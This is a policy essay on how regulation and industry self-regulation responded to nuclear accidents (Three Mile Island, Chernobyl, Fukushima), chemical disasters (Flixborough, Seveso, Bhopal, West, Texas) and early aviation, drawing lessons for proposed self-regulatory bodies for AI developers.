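In *Three Mile Island: A Nuclear Crisis in Historical Perspective*, Walker (2004) describes what the NRC did next. He worked for the agency as a historian, though it let him reach his own conclusions. The NRC made some changes quickly. It put in direct telephone lines to every plant, because communications had been very poor early in the accident, and stationed more inspectors permanently on site. It required more simulator training, set stricter licensing requirements for senior operators, and ordered companies to make control room instruments easier to understand.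 It also opened an office to collect reports of faults from all plants. In 1977 the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there caught the problem in time, but no warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

Emergency planning caused more argument. The NRC wanted state and local governments to plan for direct exposure to radiation within about 10 miles of a plant, and for contaminated food within about 50. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. But it could not force a state or county to write one, so the rule gave local politicians something close to a veto. Officials on Long Island used it against the Shoreham plant, which cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service.

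The government enforced the new rules seriously at first. The NRC hired 146 inspectors, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. It also cites a 1995 study that found the new safety regime had cut the profits existing plants could expect from staying open by more than 90%.

Enforcement then weakened. In the mid-1990s a Republican Congress moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and Senator Pete Domenici threatened to gut the agency if it didn't treat the industry more gently. By the late 1990s fines and recorded violations had dropped markedly. Better-run plants could also explain the drop, but its timing suggests that political pressure had an effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's safety standards, later found that the NRC audited only about 5% of the activities at plants each year.

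### How INPO works

The chief executives of the nuclear utilities set up a joint committee within two weeks of the accident, and this led to INPO, the operators' own inspection body. INPO began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO senior executive.

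All the plants report the same types of data on equipment, power output and mishaps to INPO, which uses them to decide how closely to watch each plant. A team of experienced nuclear staff then visits the plant and compares its practices with the best in the industry. The team writes up any serious gap as an "area for improvement", with its causes, and INPO works with the plant to close it. INPO also sends out reports on mishaps so that other plants can avoid repeating them.

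INPO presses plants to follow its advice through what a scholar quoted by Walker calls "management by embarrassment". Every year it invites the chief executives to a closed session and shows them a ranking of performers from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive near the bottom has to face other executives who could lose a great deal if his plant had an accident.

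Poor performers may also pay more for insurance. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own private insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute.

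INPO also depends on the government regulator, the NRC, which accepts INPO's accreditation of operator training and checks the process once a year. More importantly, the NRC can close a plant, which INPO can't. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for two years because operators and supervisors routinely slept on duty, and INPO pressed the operating company's board into replacing its chief executive. The board would probably have been slower to listen if the plant had still been earning money.

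Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies accepted so much interference because their leaders believed a disaster at one plant would hurt them all. INPO gave them a way to act on that belief. A company then saved less by neglecting safety and relying on the others, because its neglect showed up in the rankings and could raise its insurance premiums.

The executives also acted out of self-interest. Walker reports that they wanted to keep the NRC out of their management, and good behaviour was the best way to do it. Cooperation was also easier because utilities hardly competed. Most had a monopoly in their own region and charged state-approved prices, so a company lost nothing by telling another how it had fixed a pump.

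### Whether American reactors became safer

The plants certainly ran better. They produced 50% to 60% of their maximum possible output in the 1970s, about 70% a decade later, and usually more than 90% in recent years. Walker reports that automatic shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' total radiation dose fell steadily after the mid-1980s. A typical American reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Workers' total dose per reactor fell by roughly 90% between 1980 and the 2010s.

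Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and INPO started work just as the NRC was tightening its rules. Companies also had commercial reasons to improve, since INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and, according to Camacho, found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But any such model has to assume an answer to the disputed question of what the plants would have done without INPO.

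Fewer shutdowns don't necessarily mean a lower risk of a meltdown either. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) before the Three Mile Island accident. They have run for more than 4,500 since, without another meltdown. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same, there would be about a one in ten chance that the only meltdown would happen in the first 500. This is modest evidence that the risk fell, but it doesn't rule out luck.

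Near misses are less reassuring. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water. Neither the NRC nor INPO had prevented this. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 14 near misses at American plants in 2010, though most were much less serious than Davis-Besse.

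American reactors probably did become safer, and the training and information sharing that both bodies promoted addressed the main causes of the 1979 accident. But some of this improvement may now be at risk. The NRC plans to inspect plants less, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may well be true, but if INPO gets some of its influence from the NRC, weakening the NRC could weaken INPO too.

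The AI Now Institute fears losing safety rules that include the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that plants have no trouble meeting the existing dose limits.

### The response to Chernobyl

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the fallout two days later. In the first international response, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within about five months. One addressed the Soviet silence by requiring countries to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other set out how countries can ask for and provide help.

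This was remarkably fast for the Cold War. The IAEA already had lawyers and nuclear experts whom both sides trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The conventions also required very little. A government can promise to report accidents without changing its reactors, so the two treaties could reduce the harm from the next accident but could do little to prevent it.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety addressed prevention later, in 1994. Its members report on their own plants every few years, and the other members review the reports. INPO wrote part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, prepared for a meeting in Vienna in April 2026. The convention has no penalties for countries with poor standards. Like INPO, it relies on embarrassment, but it has no insurer or regulator to add pressure.

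Operators also copied INPO directly when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its members review one another's plants and share information about mishaps. WANO has survived a good deal of political conflict. When Russia's war on Ukraine made the Moscow centre unacceptable to some utilities, they moved to the Paris centre and stayed in WANO. The association is now developing a centre in Shanghai.

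Changes to the Chernobyl type of reactor, the RBMK, reduced the risk most directly. Soviet engineers used more highly enriched fuel and added material to absorb neutrons, which made the reactors more stable at low power. They also made emergency shutdown faster and altered the control rods, whose design had briefly increased the power when operators inserted them. None of this needed a treaty, since one government owned all the reactors. That government could have acted earlier, because tests at another RBMK in 1983 had revealed the problem with the rods.

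No RBMK reactor has melted down since Chernobyl, but even the improved ones lack a strong containment building like the one that held in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs as a condition of joining the European Union, while Russia still runs several.

### The response to Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent one, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. In 2013 the authority set stricter standards for earthquake protection, tsunami protection and backup power, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones.

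Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has enforced its safety rules against powerful companies. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it didn't lift the ban until the end of 2023. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Fewer than half of Japan's reactors have returned to service, so there isn't enough operating experience to measure the change in risk. But a plant with higher sea walls and generators out of reach of the water should survive a tsunami like the one in 2011.

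The international response to Fukushima was weaker than the response to Chernobyl. The IAEA's members agreed on a non-binding action plan in 2011. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed countries to upgrade their older reactors. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Much less fallout had reached other countries than after Chernobyl, and no gap in the rules was as obvious as the earlier lack of a duty to warn neighbours. Upgrading old reactors would also have cost far more than promising to report accidents.

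The slowdown in construction after Chernobyl left countries relying longer on these older reactors, which Makarin and colleagues found had more accidents. US regulators originally licensed reactors for 40 years, but most reactors now have permission to run for 60 and some for 80. Better training and inspection may have made reactors safer for their age, but public opposition and high costs kept safer designs from replacing them. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on risk.

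### Proposals for an INPO for AI

Other industries have tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, asked whether oil companies could create a similar body "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. In its chapter *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission insisted that government oversight and reform by the industry had to go together. It also wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but in 2011 the companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

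Bhardwaj would have AI companies follow the nuclear operators' example voluntarily. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, prefers a model with more legal force, that of FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms fund to regulate themselves. A firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes binding rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve, and it can fine members or bar them from the business.

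Under his plan, Congress would make every large AI developer join a similar body. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests before release. The body could suspend the model and fine a company that ignored this requirement. A new federal agency could overrule the body, or go to court if the body failed to act. Minor changes to the tests would take effect immediately, so the rules could keep up with new models.

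In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body on the same model. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a Lawfare podcast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred something like the aviation regulator, and Sam Altman of OpenAI something closer to nuclear governance. So far the companies have signed only a voluntary accord with the White House. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

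The AI industry does have some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few frontier developers, perhaps a dozen by Thomas's count, so they could all meet in one room, and an accident at one could damage the reputation of the rest. They also have the beginnings of an organisation in the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some work on risk and includes all the major American developers except Elon Musk's xAI. But membership is voluntary, and the forum has no legal authority and no government supervisor.

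Competition is a much bigger obstacle for AI developers than it was for the utilities. Thomas quotes Anthropic explaining that it dropped a safety commitment on new models because it made little sense to be bound alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A developer that shared what it learned from a failed test might reveal how it trained the model. Even in the nuclear industry, INPO now has to sign confidentiality agreements with new reactor companies before they will talk to it. Developers might also worry that an agreement to delay their models would break competition law. A statute could fix that problem, and Thomas's plan would do so.

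Insurance offers little help while insurers are excluding AI damage from their policies. Developers also cannot yet rank one another the way INPO ranks nuclear plants, because they have no agreed measure comparable to shutdowns or radiation doses, and because a model that behaves well in a test can still behave badly in use.

AI also lacks a regulator like the NRC. In 2026 the American government used export controls and informal pressure to hold back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then negotiated the restrictions away. Lawfare reports that neither side thinks this improvised approach is working. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will become more important because Congress is slow and the courts have weakened federal agencies. But those weaknesses would also make it harder for the government to back up an AI version of INPO when a member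 refused to cooperate.

Giving the private body more power over its members also means adding appeals and procedures, which take away some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. The Cato Institute points to a case in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member by a fast-track process before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The objection is fair, though a review lasting a few weeks would still be much quicker than an act of Congress.

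The newest reactor companies are a discouraging precedent for AI. Many come from Silicon Valley, and one, Oklo, is backed by Altman. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although Oklo hoped to join within the year. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers, who haven't seen the benefits, are more likely to regard INPO as red tape. INPO has more than 40 years of results, and the nuclear industry has already had a major accident. If companies still hesitate to join, AI developers will probably join a similar body only if the law requires it.

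## What chemical disasters did to the law and to the companies

A gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed more people in a few days than doctors have traced to all reactor accidents combined. No country stopped making chemicals because of it, and the world now makes far more of them. Governments did pass new laws after Bhopal and other chemical accidents, but some did not take effect at the plants for more than a decade, and the United States has repeatedly adopted and rolled back one of the latest since 2017.

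### Flixborough and Seveso

In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough, in eastern England, processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used to make nylon, in a row of large reactors. On 27 March staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe so that production could continue, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Nobody drew a plan of the pipe, tested it under pressure, or properly calculated whether it would hold. On 1 June it burst, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room. Many more would have died if the main office block had not been empty that day, a Saturday.

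Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act within two months, but an official committee had recommended such a law in 1972, and the bill was already before Parliament when the plant exploded. Rules for plants like Flixborough took much longer because nobody had drafted them beforehand. The government set up an advisory committee on major hazards at the end of 1974, but Britain did not make regulations on notification until 1982. These required companies to notify the authorities of large stores of dangerous substances.

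By then another accident had happened in Italy. On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a factory north of Milan owned by the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, and a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product, settled on the town of Seveso. Nobody died at the time. Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, and thousands of animals died. Later studies found more cases of some cancers than expected in the most contaminated areas. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities about the dioxin, and the authorities did not start evacuating residents until 16 days after the accident.

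The European Community adopted the Seveso Directive in June 1982, almost six years after the accident. It required companies that held more than set amounts of dangerous substances to work out what could go wrong, plan for emergencies and inform the authorities. Governments had to make sure that people living nearby knew what to do. These rules addressed what had gone wrong in 1976, when officials and residents had no idea what the factory could release.

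The directive is one of the world's most durable industrial safety laws. The European Union replaced it with stricter versions in 1996 and 2012, and it now covers about 12,000 sites. In 2001 a store of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode, blew up in Toulouse and killed 31 people, and two years later the EU tightened its rules for that substance. The accident that gave the directive its name caused no immediate deaths, so, as with Three Mile Island, the number of people killed is a poor guide to the response.

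### Bhopal and the American response

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The water set off a violent reaction, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas drifted over crowded neighbourhoods where people were asleep. Barnett and King put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000. The Indian government eventually recorded 5,295 deaths for compensation, and campaigners, who also count people who died years later, give much higher figures. Several safety systems were out of use that night. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker and the Indian government blamed poor design and maintenance, but nobody doubted that the gas came from the subsidiary's plant.

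Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans could easily imagine a similar disaster at home. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical from the Institute plant sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. Most of it concerned emergencies. States had to set up commissions and local committees to plan for chemical accidents, and companies had to tell them which hazardous substances they held.

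The best-known part of the law, which Beierle calls a "low-profile provision" in *Environmental Information Disclosure*, had little to do with accidents. It required manufacturers to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they had released or sent elsewhere as waste, and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the figures in a Toxics Release Inventory. Most of these releases were routine and legal. A plant could report very low emissions and still have a tank that might poison a city, so the inventory addressed a different danger from the one that had alarmed Congress.

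Congress turned to accident prevention in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, almost six years after Bhopal and a year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers. The amendments led to a process-safety standard, issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1992, which requires companies to analyse a plant's hazards and review any modification before making it. A proper review would probably have stopped the Flixborough bypass. The amendments also led to the EPA's Risk Management Program rule, finished in 1996, which requires companies to plan for accidents, including a worst case, and file the plan with the government. Finally, they created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't fine anyone or write rules.

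Each of these took years to start. Companies did not have to file their first risk management plans until June 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal, and the Chemical Safety Board did not open until 1998 because it had no budget before then. Plants in the programme reported about 150 serious accidents a year between 2004 and 2013, and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. The drop is encouraging, but without similar records from before the rules, it is hard to tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

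### How publishing emissions can reduce them

The Toxics Release Inventory let companies release any amount that other laws allowed, as long as they reported it. Yet annual reported releases and transfers fell by 45%, or 1.3 billion pounds, between 1988 and 1995, according to Fung and O'Rourke in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*. The programme cost the EPA only about $23 million a year. By 2001 the industries that had reported from the start had cut their releases by 54.5%, according to the EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 2001 Public Data Release* (2018).

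Publishing the figures could lead companies to cut their emissions in several ways. Some managers had never added up what their plants were losing, and the company had paid for any solvent that escaped into the air. Neighbours, campaigners and journalists could also compare plants and go after the worst, which Fung and O'Rourke think was the most important effect. The companies that rank worst get nearly all the attention, and when they improve, others take their place and come under the same pressure, so the acceptable level of pollution keeps falling without any official having to set it.

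The chemical industry evidently thought publicity mattered. Its trade association opposed the inventory at almost every stage and sued the EPA in 1994 for adding about 300 chemicals to the list.

The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because companies report their own emissions and mostly estimate them. In the 1990s the EPA inspected about 3% of the companies each year, and up to a third of the plants that should have reported failed to do so. Fung and O'Rourke acknowledge that some of the reductions existed only on paper, as when companies reclassified recycling as part of the production process. Changes in the rules could also lower the reported figures. Reported releases fell by 15% between 2001 and 2002, but the EPA attributed this largely to a court decision about what metal mines had to report. Excluding metal mines, reported releases rose by 5%, mostly because of one facility.

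Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the readings. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, which says that in many kinds of real data about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit it, which suggests that plants were reporting them inaccurately. Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. Companies' own figures had indicated a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a ProPublica reporter who went to investigate found that there wasn't one.

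It is also unclear how much of the real reduction was due to disclosure. No one had recorded these emissions before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trends before and after disclosure began. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries, which had reported some of the largest reductions. She found that their toxic emissions fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the government did limit. Much of the improvement was therefore a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals were also significantly cleaner. Bui concluded that disclosure had probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments the information they needed to write stricter rules.

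Disclosure probably reduced emissions, though by less than the headline figures suggest, and it seems to have worked best where a regulator could act on the information. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents publicly might have similar benefits, but the reports would be harder to check. The EPA can measure a factory's emissions with a monitor outside the fence, but outsiders have no comparable way to measure what happens inside a developer's computers.

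### The industry's own code of conduct

The share of people with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, adopted Responsible Care, a code that every member had to follow. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution, process safety and talking to neighbours.

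The code set no targets for emissions or accidents. Each company set its own goals, judged its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory to test whether the code worked. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, collected data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals, then compared the result with their estimate of what a plant of that size and type would normally emit that year. This let them judge how well a company ran its plants, regardless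 of what it made.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies that did not, and after joining they improved more slowly. Over the same years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Companies outside the programme began improving faster after 1990, while members kept to about their old pace.

The evidence that Responsible Care members did worse is fairly weak. The result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, although that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have counted their emissions more carefully than non-members. There is stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, because none of the tests showed any benefit. King and Lenox suspect that the code worked as a "smoke screen".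 On this view, a company with a poor record could join, look like the other members, and have less reason to improve.

The code was meant to do more than cut emissions, and there is better evidence that it reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller figure, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

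The larger estimate relies on a questionable assumption. To separate the effect of membership from other differences between members and non-members, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assumed that regulators' pressure on companies over pollution made them more likely to join but had no other effect on accidents. But a manager who expects a pollution inspection may well fix leaking valves too, which would prevent accidents with or without the code. The smaller estimate is also uncertain, because matching can't account for differences that the data don't record. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but it is doubtful that it prevented two-thirds of them.

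From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This met one of the main criticisms of the code, but it seems to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of 821 plants, found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

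King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, as the NRC could in support of INPO. The auditors were outsiders, but they could not close a plant.

The code was more successful at protecting the companies' reputations. Barnett and King estimate that an average accident at one company cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five years after it. The loss was negligible once Responsible Care had begun, because accidents at member companies no longer hurt the others as much. Members had held thousands of plant tours and got to know local officials, so an accident may have come as less of a shock. Investors also had good reason to be less worried by then, since the industry had survived Bhopal without ruinous new rules.

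### The response in India

India passed new laws about as quickly as the United States did. Its Environment (Protection) Act of May 1986 came five months before the American right-to-know law and gave the central government broad powers over pollution and hazardous substances. India then amended its Factories Act in 1987, issued detailed rules on hazardous chemicals in 1989, and passed a law in 1991 requiring companies that handled such chemicals to insure the public against accidents.

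Enforcement was much weaker. Indian states had too few factory inspectors, and India never set up a public inventory like the American one, so campaigners and journalists could do little to make up for the shortage. In May 2020 styrene gas leaked from a plastics plant in Visakhapatnam and killed at least 11 people. The year before, the company had admitted to operating without a valid environmental clearance. Of the three tests of effective regulation, India met the first soon after Bhopal but often failed the second, so it is unlikely to have met the third.

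The disaster therefore led to less protection in the country where it happened than in the United States, which already had a large environmental agency, courts that companies feared, and well-funded campaigners who had wanted a right-to-know law for years. An AI disaster could have a similarly uneven effect, with the best new rules coming from governments already able to enforce them.

A law of March 1985 also gave India's government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and it sued Union Carbide for more than $3 billion. In February 1989 it settled for $470 million, with the approval of India's Supreme Court. More than 570,000 people eventually received compensation, so the settlement came to an average of roughly $800 each before interest. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in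 prison. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman in 1984, never returned to India to stand trial. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement and make the company pay more.

### What happened to Union Carbide

The settlement did not come close to bankrupting Union Carbide. Insurance covered much of it, and investors had feared worse, so the company's share price rose on the news. Bhopal did the company more damage indirectly. Its shares had become cheap after the disaster, and in 1985 a smaller company, GAF, tried to take it over. Union Carbide fought off the bid by borrowing heavily to buy back shares, and then had to sell some of its best businesses, including Eveready batteries and Glad bags.

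Union Carbide had nearly 100,000 employees in 1984 and about 12,000 when Dow Chemical completed its purchase of the company in 2001. Most of its plants and brands continued under other owners. Union Carbide survives as a subsidiary of Dow, which says it never owned or operated the Bhopal plant and has no responsibility for it.

This shut down one company only in a loose sense, and it took 16 years. Union Carbide was profitable and had many products when the disaster happened, so it had businesses to sell. An AI developer with one main product might not last nearly as long.

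### Why no country gave up chemicals

The rest of the industry was frightened for a while. Barnett and King quote an insurance broker who said in a 1985 trade magazine that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything involving chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. But the industry kept growing. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world's capacity to make chemicals other than medicines almost doubled between 2000 and 2017, to about 2.3 billion tonnes a year. India now has one of the largest chemical industries in the world.

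The main reason is that chemicals have no substitute, whereas coal and gas can replace a reactor. A country that stopped making or importing chemicals would have to do without artificial fertilizer, most medicines, plastics, and the chlorine that makes its water safe to drink. No serious political party has proposed this.

People angry about a chemical accident could demand that governments or companies give up a particular chemical or process, which was much less than ending the industry, and they sometimes got it. The American government banned the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, which manufacturers made from the chemical that the Seveso factory produced. Bayer, a later owner of the plant at Institute, stopped making methyl isocyanate there in 2011, although only after an explosion elsewhere in the plant had killed two workers in 2008. Opponents of nuclear power had fewer such options, because nearly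 all reactors carry some risk of a meltdown.

Tighter rules don't seem to have held the industry back much either. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that American manufacturers' releases of listed chemicals fell by 15% between 2014 and 2023, while manufacturing's contribution to the economy grew by 13%. The agency had a political reason to present this as a success for business, and the figures depend on the same self-reporting. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the fear that strict rules after a disaster must ruin an industry.

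### West, Texas, and the fight over the risk management rule

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertilizer store in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to fight the fire or help, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and a school. The company had reported its stock of ammonium nitrate to the state, as the 1986 law required, but nobody had trained the volunteer firefighters to recognise the danger. The company had only $1 million of liability insurance.

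Within four months of the explosion, President Obama ordered federal agencies to review chemical safety. The EPA published stronger risk management rules in January 2017, almost four years after the explosion and a week before Obama left office. The rules required companies to hire independent auditors after an accident, and required some industries to consider whether they could use safer chemicals or processes. But they didn't add ammonium nitrate to the list of covered substances, so an identical store of fertilizer would have escaped the new requirements unless it also held something else on the list. The response was therefore partly misdirected, although the rules might have prevented other kinds of accident. Texas did pass a modest law in 2015 that let fire marshals inspect stores of ammonium nitrate and required owners to keep it away from anything flammable.

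A dispute about the cause then helped opponents of the federal rule. In May 2016 the federal agency that investigates arson announced that someone had started the fire deliberately. Industry groups argued that the accident no longer justified new safety rules and asked the EPA to reconsider. Their argument was weak because a fire of any origin could have set off fertilizer stored in wooden bins. Still, the episode shows how a late finding about the cause of an accident can weaken support for a law, even when the remedy is the same.

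The EPA under President Trump suspended the rule in 2017, a court reinstated it in 2018, and the agency repealed most of the important parts in 2019. President Biden's EPA restored and extended those parts in 2024. The second Trump administration's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), an EPA proposal from February 2026, would cut them back again. The proposal would change 14 areas of the programme, according to the American law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). Sidley adds that companies, states or environmental groups have challenged every version in court, and that most of these lawsuits are pending but dormant.

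In August 2026 another law firm reported that the public comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year (Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026)). The 2024 rule gave companies until May 2027 to start the independent audits and the studies of safer technology. The 2019 repeal had removed the same requirements before their first deadline. More than 13 years after the explosion at West, no plant had therefore yet had to meet either requirement. The older parts of the programme, which date from 1996, remain in force.

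The delay probably mattered a great deal. If the EPA had finished the rule in 2014, companies would have spent several years and a lot of money complying before a hostile administration took office, and some might have preferred to keep the rule. Industries often defend rules they have already adapted to. For example, when the White House tried to close the Chemical Safety Board in 2025, the American Chemistry Council (formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association) lobbied to save it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. The council said its members found the board's reports and recommendations valuable.

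The Trump administration argued that the Chemical Safety Board "duplicates substantial capabilities" in the EPA and OSHA (Chemistry World, *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*). There is some overlap, but those agencies write and enforce the rules, so they are badly placed to investigate whether the rules failed. The Clean Air Act established the board, so a president can't abolish it alone and has to persuade Congress to stop funding it (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB and the 119th Congress*, 2025). Congress has refused every time. In January 2026, large majorities of both parties voted to give the board $14 million, enough to last through September (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*).

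The president's next budget again proposed no funding for the board, his sixth attempt to defund it since 2017. The proposal drew attention in May 2026 because the board was investigating a chemical disaster at a mill in Longview, Washington. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that the local congresswoman, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, wanted the funding restored and sat on the committee that would decide whether to restore it.

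## Why aviation and medicines grew under rules made after disasters

Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. People who want AI regulated often point to aviation, because flying became much safer and much more common after crashes led to stricter rules. Medicines have a similar history, although economists have argued for fifty years about whether the rules cost too much.

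### An industry that asked for rules

Before 1926 the American government had no general power over civil flying. Anyone could build an aeroplane, call himself a pilot and sell rides. That year's Air Commerce Act let the Department of Commerce license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. Crashes were common, but no single disaster prompted the law. Industry leaders wanted it because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their "full commercial potential" without federal safety standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Frightened travellers could take the train instead, and a careful airline had no easy way to prove that it was safer than a careless one.

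Later laws did follow particular crashes. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing a US senator, Bronson Cutting. A Senate inquiry blamed the government's aviation bureau, and Congress replaced it in 1938.

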